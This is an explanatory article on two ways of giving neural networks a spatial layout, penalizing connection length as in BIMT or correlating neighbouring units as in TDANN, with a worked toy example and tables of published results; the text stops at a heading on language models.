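# Penalizing Connection Length or Correlating Neighbouring Units: Two Ways to Organize a Neural Network in Space

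## What it means to give a neural network a spatial layout

A neural network is a function that turns inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, into outputs, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through many simple units. In most networks the units have no location. A researcher can give each unit a position on a line, a grid or a sheet, and then train the network with an added loss term that depends on those positions. Two kinds of term are common. A connection-length penalty increases with the strength of each connection and the distance between the units it joins. An activation-smoothness loss is lower when nearby units have correlated responses to the same inputs.

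Both ideas come from neuroscience. Long nerve fibres use energy, take up space and delay signals, and in many parts of the cortex neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. One long-standing theory holds that the brain develops these smooth maps because it keeps its wiring short. Some network designers rely on this theory and encourage smoothness instead of penalizing connection length directly. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), for instance, describes its smoothness loss as a proxy for wiring cost. If the proxy is good, the choice between the two approaches is mostly a matter of convenience, but if it is poor, they may organize a network quite differently.

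### Units, weights and the training loss

A single unit does very little. It takes the numbers coming from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function σ. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. A popular choice of σ, the rectified linear unit, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units stand in layers: an input layer that holds the data, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write a whole layer in one line:

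a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

Here a⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activations in layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of weights leading into that layer, and b⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of its biases. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every unit in the previous layer, although training may bring some of those weights close to zero.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. The usual method, gradient descent, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Any other quantity that varies smoothly enough with the weights can join the loss as a second term:

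total loss = task loss + λ × extra term

Gradient descent acts only on the sum, so the strength setting λ determines how much task error can rise in exchange for a given improvement in the extra term. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Researchers mostly choose λ by trial and error. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, compared two spatial losses on small image classifiers, training ten networks for each loss at each of six strengths from 0.1 to 3.

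The best-known extra term that acts on weights is L1 regularization, λ Σ|wᵢ|, which adds up their absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. L2 regularization adds up squares instead. The slope of a square approaches zero as the weight does, so L2 shrinks weights without making them exactly zero. The slope of the L1 term keeps the magnitude λ however small the weight gets, so a weight settles at zero when the task loss pulls it away from there with a slope smaller than λ. *L2 and L1 penalties*, a course handout by Fleuret, illustrates this with a task loss of (x − 1)² + (x − 1)³/6. The slope of this loss at zero is −3/2, so any λ above 3/2 puts the minimum of the loss plus the penalty at exactly zero.

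Fleuret also trained a small image network on 1,000 handwritten digits with several strengths of L1 penalty. At λ = 0.00005, the penalty zeroed 10.6% of the weights, and test error rose only from 6.4% to 6.8%. At λ = 0.0005, it zeroed 93.9%, and the network got more than half of the test digits wrong. The L1 penalty does not depend on where a connection runs, but the most common connection-length penalty adds this by multiplying each weight in L1 by the distance it spans.

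An activation-smoothness loss needs a measure of how alike two units respond, and the usual one is the Pearson correlation. Show the network a batch of inputs and record the activations x₁, x₂, … of one unit and y₁, y₂, … of another. With x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. Two units that rise and fall in exact proportion have r = 1, units that move in exact opposition have r = −1, and units driven by unrelated inputs have r near 0. The scale of the activations doesn't affect r. A unit with activations 1, 2, 3 and another with 10, 20, 30 correlate perfectly, though the second may need weights ten times as large and would then incur a larger weight penalty.

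### Why positions have to come from outside

The order of units within a fully connected layer is arbitrary, although diagrams draw them in columns, as if the third unit sat next to the fourth. If two hidden units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. This property is called permutation symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) expresses it for a network with one hidden layer, W₂σ(W₁x), where reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ by the same permutation leaves the function unchanged. A hidden layer of n units has n! such relabellings, which is 24 for four units and more than three and a half million for ten. As *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes, these numbers multiply across layers.

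The task loss is the same for every spatial arrangement of a network's units, and so is the L1 penalty, since a sum of absolute weights does not depend on the order of its terms. Neither gives training any reason to put related units side by side. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) tested whether related units end up together anyway. They trained recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another, on twenty small cognitive tasks, with 400 hidden units laid out on a 20 × 20 grid. They grouped the important units by the tasks each took part in, measured how scattered the groups were, and compared the results with 10,000 random shuffles of those units. Networks trained with no penalty, or with L1 alone, looked no more orderly than the shuffled ones. Only the networks trained with a penalty on connection length, plus occasional swaps of units to shorten the wiring,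 were clearly more orderly.

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, are a partial exception. Each unit takes input from one patch of the image, which gives it a rough location. But many units apply different filters to the same patch, and those units have no order among themselves.

Researchers choose the positions, and they have done so in several ways. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, space the units of each layer evenly along a row and stack the rows. Truong and Hasson arrange a layer of 121 units in an 11 × 11 grid, where a unit's neighbours are the three, five or eight units in the cells touching its own. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (2025) scatters 131 recurrent units at random around a circle. *Emergent Structures and Lifetime Structure Evolution in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) derives the distances between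 units deeper in the network from the distances between pixels in the input image.

Assigning positions to a network's units does not change the function it computes. Distance matters only when a term in the loss depends on it. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) argues, conversely, that modular wiring is useful when the amount of wire is limited. Units without positions have no such limit, so imposing modular wiring on them restricts the network without saving any wire.

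### Three meanings of modularity

Much of the interest in spatial layouts comes from the hope that they will make networks modular. "Modular" can refer to at least three properties, and a network can have one without the others.

A structural module is a group of units strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the rest. The standard score for a grouping, Q, is the share of connections that fall within groups minus the share expected if the same units were wired at random. Q is 0 when connections fall within groups only as often as expected by chance, and for g equal groups it can reach at most 1 − 1/g, which is 1/2 for two groups (Béna and Goodman, 2021, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*). Q can be computed from a list of connections and a proposed grouping, without knowing where the units are or what they respond to.

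Functional specialization is the degree to which a group of units serves one task or category and not others. The most direct test is ablation, which means fixing the group's activity at zero or another value to see what the network can no longer do. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats modularity as a pronounced form of specialization, a reasonable usage but one that is easy to confuse with structural modularity.

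*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested how closely separation in wiring tracks separation in function. Two modules of 25 units each received an image of a different handwritten digit. The correct answer was one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity, so the modules needed to exchange only a single bit. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction of possible connections that ran between the modules and measured specialization in three ways, one of them ablation. Even with Q above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist, specialization was weak. It rose sharply only as Q neared its ceiling of 1/2. The network was small and the task artificial, but the result shows that neatly separated wiring does not establish that two modules do different jobs.

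In a functional map, the units' preferred inputs change gradually with position, or units with similar preferences cluster in patches. Of the three properties, this is the only one that cannot be defined without positions. Such maps are modelled on the brain, and *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (Margalit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists the classic examples from vision. In the primary visual cortex, the preferred angle of an edge shifts smoothly from one neuron to the next, except at pinwheel-like points where all the angles meet. Further along the visual pathway, neurons that favour faces, places, limbs or written words gather in patches.

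Some papers use one term for the combination of a structural module and a functional map. In *Growing Brains*, for example, "anatomical modularity" means that units with similar functions are both strongly coupled and close together in space. A result about this combination may hold for only one of its parts.

### A network small enough to check by hand

In a simple example, a network has two inputs, u and v, that vary independently. On a line, u is at position 1.5 and v is at 3.5. Above them are four hidden units at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and above those are two outputs, p at 1.5 and q at 3.5. Two of the hidden units, of type A, carry u to p. The other two, of type B, carry v to q. Each of these connections has weight 1, all other weights are 0, and each unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs unchanged, so p = 2u and q = 2v. Only horizontal distance counts as wire length.

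In the order AABB, each hidden unit sits half a step from its input and half a step from its output, so each uses 1 step of wire and the total is 4. Swapping the two middle units gives ABAB. The outer units still use 1 step each, but the B unit at position 2 is now 1.5 steps from both v and q, and the A unit at position 3 is 1.5 steps from both u and p. These two use 3 steps each, so the total rises to 8.

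To compute the correlations, suppose u and v each take the values +1 and −1, with all four combinations equally common. Across those combinations, an A unit responds 1, 1, −1, −1 and a B unit responds 1, −1, 1, −1. Two units of the same type therefore have r = 1, while an A and a B have r = 0. In the order AABB, the three adjacent pairs have correlations 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3. In ABAB, every adjacent pair is an A and a B, so the average is 0.

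| | AABB | ABAB |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | p = 2u, q = 2v | p = 2u, q = 2v |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 8 | 8 |
| Q, with the A path and the B path as groups | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total wire | 4 | 8 |
| Mean correlation of adjacent hidden units | 2/3 | 0 |

The task loss and L1 are the same for AABB and ABAB, but both spatial losses are lower for AABB. Both orders have perfect structural modules and perfect specialization, since every hidden unit serves exactly one output. Only the functional map differs, with two patches in AABB and none in ABAB.

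The order of the units affects what happens when a region is silenced. In the order AABB, silencing the units at positions 1 and 2 eliminates p and leaves q unchanged, whereas silencing the same positions in ABAB halves both outputs. Someone who knew which units were of type A could silence them individually in either order, but someone who could only silence whole regions would need the type A units to be grouped together, as they are in AABB.

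Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a network with four inputs to compute two formulas, each depending on a different pair of inputs. They penalized connection length and swapped the positions of units during training, and the network split into two parallel, independent paths.

The two losses agree in the toy network because its weights are fixed and only the order of the units can vary. Training also changes the weights, and the two losses can then favour different networks. A single A unit with weights of √2 on either side would carry the same signal to p with about 1.41 units of wire, while the pair of A units uses 2. A connection-length penalty therefore favours dropping the duplicate. By contrast, the activation-smoothness loss gets its entire score of 2/3 from duplicates sitting side by side.

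The first question is which loss, if either, produces structural modules, since units in the same layer can respond alike without sharing any connections. The second is whether penalizing connection length is enough to produce functional maps, since that penalty doesn't depend on what units respond to. The duplicate A unit suggests that the two losses probably also differ in weight sparsity, the share of weights that a network can do without. A fourth likely difference is in how they break permutation symmetry, since both separate AABB from ABAB but may not separate all the other relabellings equally well. The last question is whether either layout allows clean excision, which means removing a group of units to eliminate one ability permanently while preserving the others.

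## The case for penalizing connection length

Long fibres take more resources than short ones in a brain, but in an ordinary artificial network the length of a connection makes no difference. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why brains are modular and artificial networks mostly are not. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), penalizes long connections more than short ones. This favours computing something with units that sit close together, while units that have nothing to exchange can sit far apart without penalty.

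Real brains save wire, though less than they could. *The Wiring Economy Principle* compared the average connectivity of 14 people with random networks that had the same mix of connection strengths, and the brain used less wiring than almost all of them. Algorithms designed to minimize wiring could find networks that used even less, but signals in those networks would have to take much longer routes. *Features of spatial and functional segregation and integration of the primate connectome* measured the same trade-off in the primate cortex. Rewiring the cortex only to save wire reduced the wiring to 77.1% of its real value and lengthened the average path by 5%, while rewiring it only to shorten paths made them about 5% shorter and increased the wiring by 13.7%.

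*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* points out that a network built only to save wire would approach a regular lattice. The human brain instead combines local clusters with a minority of long-range links that require more wire. It is therefore a precedent for balancing wire length against performance, as adding a length term to a task loss does, but it doesn't support making λ as large as possible.

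### Jacobs and Jordan's penalty

The idea is three decades older than the current interest in it. Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, added this term to the training loss:

λ Σ dᵢⱼ · wᵢⱼ² / (1 + wᵢⱼ²)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two units. The fraction is close to w² for small weights and levels off at 1 for large ones. Ignoring λ, the penalty is about 1% of the connection's length for a weight of 0.1, half for a weight of 1, and 90% for a weight of 3. The penalty on a connection never exceeds its length, so the sum is close to the total length of the strong connections.

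The slope of the penalty is λd · 2w/(1 + w²)². It is zero at w = 0, peaks at about 0.65λd near w = 0.58, and falls to 0.06λd by w = 3. The penalty therefore shrinks medium-sized weights fastest. It barely changes large ones, and small ones shrink more and more slowly without reaching zero. The slope is also proportional to d, so if two connections have equal weights and matter equally to the task, the weight of the longer one shrinks faster.

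Jacobs and Jordan tested a bias toward short connections on the "what and where" task, a simple model of the visual system in which one pathway identifies objects and another locates them. *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi, 2000) describes the earlier version of the task by Rueckl and colleagues. One of nine objects appears in one of nine places on a 5 × 5 retina, giving 81 possible inputs. Nine output units indicate the object and nine others indicate the place. Rueckl and colleagues wired their networks by hand, and their best design gave 14 of the 18 hidden units to "what", the harder task, and 4 to "where". Jacobs and Jordan let training divide the hidden units, and the bias toward short connections produced separate modules. It also gave units local receptive and projective fields, meaning that they mostly took input from, and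 sent output to, nearby units.

Di Ferdinando and colleagues doubted that the modules had emerged by themselves. Jacobs and Jordan had placed the "what" outputs in one location and the "where" outputs in another, and a preference for short connections will divide the hidden units between the two. On this view, the researchers still designed the modules, only less directly. Later simulations support the objection. In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria describes work with Bowers in which modularity appeared only after they had limited the length of connections and also moved the two sets of outputs far enough apart.

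It is also unclear whether the length of connections matters or only their number. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks on a task with a left and a right subproblem. They selected some populations for performance alone and others for both performance and low connection cost. After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it, and the networks with the cost also performed better. But a connection cost makes connections both shorter and fewer, and Bullinaria showed that having fewer can be enough. He evolved what-and-where networks with 72 hidden units and capped the share of possible connections each network could have, regardless of where its units were. As he tightened the cap from 100% to 50%, the number of hidden units serving both tasks fell almost linearly to about zero.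 With no cap, the networks that learned fastest shared their hidden units between the tasks. A fair test of a length penalty therefore has to compare it with a penalty that reduces the number of connections regardless of length, such as L1.

### Distance times weight

BIMT makes that comparison easy, because its penalty is L1 with a distance in front of each weight:

total loss = task loss + λ (Σ d|w| + Σ y*|b|)

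d = A|Δx| + y*

The first sum runs over the weights w and the second over the biases b. Δx is the sideways distance between the two units a connection joins, as a fraction of the layer's width, and y* is the distance between adjacent layers. The setting A determines how much sideways distance counts. With A = 0, every connection has the same length y*, and the penalty is ordinary L1. Liu and colleagues also swapped the positions of units every 200 steps when doing so shortened the wiring.

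The penalty on a single weight has slope λd, compared with λ in plain L1. For the formula tasks described below, Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y* = 0.1, so a connection running straight to the next layer has length 0.1 and one crossing the full width of the layer has length 2.1. The penalty therefore pushes the long connection's weight toward zero 21 times as hard. If the task needs neither connection, plain gradient descent brings the long one to zero in a twenty-first of the time. Liu and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's steps and so narrows the difference in speed, but not the difference in where the weights settle. If the task needs both connections, the task loss must have a slope 21 times as steep to pull the long one's weight away from zero.

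A small example shows how this penalty differs from L1. Suppose the task needs two weights to add up to 1, with a loss of (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and let λ = 0.2. If both connections have length 1, the best total is 0.9, and every way of dividing it between two non-negative weights does equally well. If the second connection has length 2, the only minimum is w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0, whereas L1, which ignores length, would still allow any division. Jacobs and Jordan's penalty would also favour the short connection, but it would leave some weight on the long one because its slope is zero at zero weight.

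*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) uses a more recent variant that pushes the smallest weights hardest toward zero. The penalty is log((d − dₛ)|w| + 1), where dₛ is a constant slightly below the shortest distance. An L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2. With the logarithm and d − dₛ = 1, the penalty is 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single weight, so it favours fewer connections.

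| | Charge for one weight | Slope near w = 0 | Slope for large w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Jordan | d · w²/(1 + w²) | 0 | falls toward 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | d · \|w\| | d | d |
| Soligo and colleagues | log((d − dₛ)\|w\| + 1) | d − dₛ | falls toward 0 |

All three slopes are also multiplied by λ. Soligo and colleagues found that the logarithm gave more separate modules than the linear form for the same performance.

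### What BIMT found in small networks

Liu and colleagues first tested BIMT on formulas whose structure they already knew, so they could check whether the network's wiring matched it. The inputs were random numbers between −1 and 1. Training ran for 20,000 steps, with λ ten times as high in the middle 10,000 as at the beginning and end.

The first task had two unrelated outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and the network split into a separate path for each. The three outputs of the second task, x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², shared terms, so the efficient solution is to compute each square once and reuse it. One hidden layer ended up with exactly three active units, one for each square. The third task was the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), which requires computing the quantity under the root before taking the root. One of the later layers narrowed to a single active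 unit, whose activation closely tracked that quantity.

These drawings would be less impressive if L1 alone produced similar ones. Liu and colleagues compared BIMT with L1 on one regression task, with outputs x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. Both outputs need the same two products, so a modular network would compute these in parallel and then combine them. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network with no visible modules, while BIMT gave two clear parallel modules. BIMT's test loss was slightly higher than an unpenalized network's but lower than L1's. The improvement over L1 is encouraging, but it is hard to know from a single task how far it generalizes.

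The structure came at a cost in accuracy, which Liu and colleagues report for eight tasks.

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts | loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formula with shared features | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Composed formula | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
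| Combining permutations of four objects | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Linear regression from an example (transformer) | loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues call this "no or modest" loss of performance, which is fair in absolute terms. On the composed formula, the typical error grew from about 0.01 to about 0.04, for a target that can be as large as 2.8. The relative changes were larger, with the loss on that formula rising elevenfold and the digit network making a third more mistakes. The three tasks with perfect scores are weak evidence that performance was preserved, since they were easy enough that a network could lose some precision without getting any answer wrong.

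All of these networks were tiny. The one that separated the crescents ended up with six useful hidden units. The transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, had two layers, one attention head and a width of 32. Every experiment took two hours or less on a laptop processor.

### How much of the structure is in the drawing

Liu and colleagues want people to see modules with the naked eye, but a drawing can make a network look more modular than it is in two ways. First, they drew each weight with a thickness proportional to its size relative to the largest weight in its layer, so small weights are present but, as they acknowledge, too thin to see. Second, the order of the units changes how modular the network looks. AABB and ABAB, the two arrangements of the four-unit network described earlier, have the same connections and the same Q, but AABB would look far more modular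 on paper. Part of BIMT's neatness must come from sorting the units, and indeed L1 with swaps but no distance term already gave reasonably readable drawings.

A pruning test best answers the worry that weights drawn as lines too thin to see might still matter. Liu and colleagues took the regression networks, deleted all parameters below a threshold, and recorded how the test loss changed as they raised the threshold. If the invisible weights contributed much to the network's output, the loss would climb quickly. BIMT kept the loss lower than L1 did for the same number of remaining parameters. L1 with the distance term but no swaps did equally well, so the distance term explains BIMT's advantage in this test.

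They also deleted each remaining weight in turn from the network for the two crescents, and every deletion caused mistakes. They read the arithmetic directly from the formula networks. One network squares a number by computing roughly −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), where σ is a smooth variant of the rectified linear unit. This gives 0.98 for x = 1 and 0.83 for x = −1. The correct answer is 1 in both cases, so the network's squaring is recognizable but rough.

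In another check, they added noise of about one part in a million to the starting weights of the modular-addition network. The modules mostly stayed where they were, but the wiring near the output changed considerably. This weakens the drawings somewhat as evidence, because each shows one of many solutions that training might have reached, and its details may be accidental. The checks also don't include a score for how separate the modules are, which would be the most direct measurement.

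Soligo and colleagues trained agents to move around small grid worlds, reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles or choosing the right key. They defined a module's isolation as the share of its total connection weight that stays inside it. They grouped the units twice, once by their wiring and once by how their activations correlated, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Both isolation and agreement rose with the strength of the penalty on connection length.

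They then removed the distance term and the swaps separately. Each had raised isolation, but by less as the penalty grew stronger, probably because very sparse networks fall into separate paths anyway, much as Bullinaria's did. The distance term also improved the agreement between wiring and activity, increasingly so at high strengths, while the swaps did not. This is better evidence for length penalties than the drawings, because the distance term made units that were wired together also respond together, which sparsity alone did not do.

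Even so, modular weights do not guarantee a simple computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined two image-recognition transformers after pruning. Their weights had become more modular, but their circuits, the parts of the network needed to recognize each class, had not become simpler. The paper's suggested explanation is that pruning deletes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized, whereas training for sparsity or modularity can organize the computation itself. BIMT trains for modularity, so the result does not refute it, but anyone who wants simple circuits should measure the circuits as well as the weights.

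### Larger networks and movable units

Little evidence supports length penalties at larger scales. Soligo and colleagues used two hidden layers of 32 units. At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the agents' success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle worlds and by 0.8% in the world with keys. The networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters, but training took 17% longer. An agent trained the same way to play the video game Pong achieved a perfect score with only 37 parameters. Researchers have also applied a length penalty to sheets of about a thousand units in a vision model, but those sheets took their input from a much larger image network without one.

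BIMT is also harder to apply to language models. Liu and colleagues had to remove layer normalization from their small transformer, because it rescales a layer's activations and conflicts with keeping most of them at zero. Their two-layer model trained well without it, but larger transformers usually depend on it. Sparsity without a length penalty scales better. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes GPT-2-style language models in which only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. After every training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It ignores the positions of units, so it provides a baseline that a length penalty for language models would have to beat.

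A different line of work lets the units move. Simply training their coordinates by gradient descent would not work, because halving every coordinate halves Σ d|w| without changing what the network computes. The units would move together until the penalty disappeared. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) expect this collapse wherever distance is only penalized, and they avoid it by making distance useful. Their networks communicate in brief pulses, which take longer to arrive the farther they travel. Since the task is to recognize spoken digits, where timing matters, some units benefit from being far apart. The length penalty acts only on the weights, so moving units closer together does not directly reduce it.

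Mészáros and colleagues compared the length penalty with plain L1 in networks with 128 hidden units, using 20 random starts per setting. Modularity kept rising as the length penalty grew stronger, while under L1 it peaked and then fell. L1 did better on clustering, which measures how often two units connected to a third are also connected to each other. Accuracy declined as regularization increased. The results support the claim that penalizing distance promotes modules, but not that it promotes every kind of local structure.

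Some methods replace the penalty by building distance into the connections themselves. In LeWi, from *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026), each unit has learned coordinates, and units in neighbouring layers connect only if they lie within a fixed radius of each other. Only the prediction loss moves the units together or apart. Erb, Boccato and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions*, go further and set the size of each weight to one divided by the distance, so the network learns positions instead of weights. With 2,048 hidden units, their network recognized handwritten digits with 92.2% accuracy, against 97.5% for an ordinary network of the same width. The ordinary network had about 150 times as many parameters, but one with 14 hidden units and roughly the same number of parameters as theirs reached 94.3%. When distance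 determines the weights, moving a unit toward one partner also changes its connections to all the others. A penalty is less restrictive, because a long connection can stay strong if it improves performance on the task enough.

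## The case for making neighbouring units respond alike

A length penalty is simplest to apply when each weight belongs to a single connection, with a single length. In a convolutional network, units all over the image share the same filter weights, so one weight can span many distances. Margalit and colleagues therefore trained nearby units to respond alike instead of penalizing length in their Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network (TDANN), a model of the primate visual system. They estimated the wiring length afterwards.

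According to the wiring theory, the brain has smooth maps because its connections are short. The method of correlating neighbouring units relies on the converse, that smooth maps lead to short connections. This is plausible because units that respond alike often share sources, so grouping them shortens the connections from those sources, as changing ABAB to AABB did in the four-unit network. But the loss doesn't include weights or connection lengths, so a network could become smoother without its connections becoming shorter.

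The practical argument is stronger. Researchers can compute a correlation for any layer of any architecture from its activations alone. Correlation also ignores the scale of the activations, so it avoids the conflict with layer normalization that Liu and colleagues encountered in their transformer. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) uses smoothness as a stand-in for wiring length in a language model.

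One concern about making neighbouring units respond alike is redundancy, since such units carry overlapping information. Some methods deliberately train against this overlap. Truong and Hasson, in *Beyond topography*, cite Barlow Twins, an image-learning method that became more accurate when its designers penalized correlated units. They also note that correlations between nearby neurons in the cortex sometimes exceed 0.4, and that redundant neurons can compensate for one another. A smoothness loss thus gives up some capacity in exchange for order, and the amount of capacity it gives up has to be measured.

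### From correlations to a loss

The calculation begins with a group of n units on the same sheet, which form P = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The network processes a batch of inputs, and each pair i gets a response correlation rᵢ. Each pair also gets a closeness score based on the distance dᵢ between its two units:

Dᵢ = 1 / (dᵢ + 1)

Closeness is 1 for two units at the same point, 1/2 at distance 1 and 1/10 at distance 9. The loss then compares the list of correlations with the list of closeness scores. Margalit and colleagues tested two ways of doing so:

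absolute loss = (1/P) Σ |rᵢ − Dᵢ|

relative loss = 1 − corr(r, D)

The absolute loss, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2020, is zero only if every correlation equals the closeness of its pair. The relative loss uses a second Pearson correlation, computed across pairs, between response correlation and closeness. It is zero whenever the response correlations rise linearly with closeness, whatever their average level. A layer whose correlations run from 0.1 to 0.3 can therefore have the same relative loss as one whose correlations run from 0.5 to 0.9.

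This difference matters most on a small sheet, where every pair is close and has a D near 1. The absolute loss can then be low only if all the units respond almost identically. To see this in the four-unit network, suppose its hidden units sit either 1 apart or 0.1 apart, and add a third option, AAAA, in which all four units carry the same signal.

| | Absolute loss, spacing 1 | Absolute loss, spacing 0.1 | Relative loss, spacing 1 | Relative loss, spacing 0.1 |
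|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ABAB | 0.51 | 0.64 | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| AAAA | 0.60 | 0.14 | undefined | undefined |

At spacing 1, the absolute loss is lowest for AABB, the sensible layout. At spacing 0.1, it is far lower for AAAA, which has lost the signal v, and only the task loss discourages that layout. The relative loss barely changes for AABB between the two spacings. It is undefined for AAAA because the correlations between units are all equal.

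Margalit and colleagues ran into this problem because they sized each layer's sheet to match the estimated area of a region of human cortex, so some sheets were much smaller than others. They found that in layers with shorter distances, the absolute loss could reach its minimum only with "pathologically high" correlations. Switching to the relative loss raised the smoothness of the edge-angle map in an early layer from 0.40 to 0.71, and that of the face-selectivity map in a later layer from 0.13 to 0.44. However, they compared the two losses at only one strength setting. Because the losses are on different scales, that setting may not have applied the same pressure in both cases, and a different one might have worked better for the absolute loss.

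Truong and Hasson used a simpler activation-smoothness loss, which averages 1 − r over immediate neighbours only. It doesn't push distant units to differ, so AAAA would score zero, the lowest possible loss. As they strengthened the loss, the average distance between strongly correlated units grew. At the highest strength it approached 5.8 grid steps, the value expected if every unit correlated with every other.

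They left distant pairs out because a loss that compares correlation with distance directly rewards similar units for clustering, which makes the clusters a result of the training objective rather than an independent discovery. This objection also applies to the relative loss. Finding that TDANN has smoother maps than an ordinary network mostly confirms that training worked. Features that the loss doesn't specify, such as the number of patches or which categories lie next to each other, are better evidence that smoothness explains how the cortex is organized.

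### TDANN and the same network without the spatial loss

TDANN is a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers. Before training, Margalit and colleagues gave the units in each layer fixed positions on that layer's own sheet. The task loss was SimCLR, which trains a network on unlabelled photographs to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. To this they added the relative loss of each layer, multiplied by a strength α of 0.25. The main control used α = 0, and they trained each version from five random starts.

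The smoothness score measures how much more two units' preferences differ at the distance where units are least alike than between the closest units. A score of 0.68 means the difference is 68% larger.

| | TDANN | Without the spatial loss | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the edge-angle map | 0.64 to 0.83 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.68 (macaque) |
| Smoothness of the map for fineness of detail | 0.38 to 0.54 | 0.23 to 0.36 | 0.53 (macaque) |
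| Pinwheel density | 2.0 to 2.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | about 3.1 (macaque) |
| Units sharply tuned to an angle | 20% to 31% | 35% to 50% | 45% (macaque) |
| Match to human category responses | 0.69 to 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.72 to 0.75 (between people) |
| Accuracy at naming objects | 43.9% | 48.5% | |

The control's edge-angle map had some order. Untrained networks with units at random positions scored only 0.03 to 0.04, so some of the control's order may come from the arrangement of positions before training. The spatial loss roughly doubled the score and brought it close to the macaque's. It also produced most of the pinwheels, which are more informative because the loss contains no term for them. But it left fewer units sharply tuned to any angle, which made the network less like the brain on that measure.

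In a later layer, TDANN developed patches of units selective for faces, bodies, places and written characters. Their number and size did not differ significantly from those of the corresponding patches in the human ventral temporal cortex. The network without the spatial loss had no identifiable patches. Face-selective units in TDANN also tended to overlap with body-selective units and avoid place-selective ones, as they do in people, although the separation from places was sharper than in the brain. TDANN also developed patches selective for objects and a large central place patch with face patches on either side, neither of which had a human counterpart.

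The match to human category responses barely depended on the spatial loss. Most of the tuning to categories therefore came from the task and the images, and the loss mainly affected where the tuned units were. The task and the images also affected the layout. When Margalit and colleagues used labels to train the network to name objects, with the same α, the smoothness of its face map fell from 0.44 to 0.09 and its patches disappeared. Training on noise or simple artificial patterns instead of photographs produced maps like those of the early visual cortex but not like those of the later visual cortex.

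To choose α, the researchers trained networks at a range of strengths. Maps were absent at zero, orderly at intermediate values and degraded at high ones. The smoothness of the edge-angle map was closest to the macaque's at α = 0.1. Pinwheel density, patch count and the smoothness of the category maps were all closest to the brain's at 0.25, where the match to human category responses was also best. The agreement between these four measures is the best evidence in the study that a single pressure could shape both early and late visual areas. But the results at 0.25 aren't independent predictions, because the researchers chose that value for its fit to the same kinds of brain data.

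The last row of the table shows the loss in accuracy. To measure accuracy, Margalit and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs. The median fell by 4.6 percentage points on a test with 1,000 categories. They call this "only slightly lower", but it means about 9% more mistakes, and the maps do not help the network name objects.

### A language model with a spatial layout

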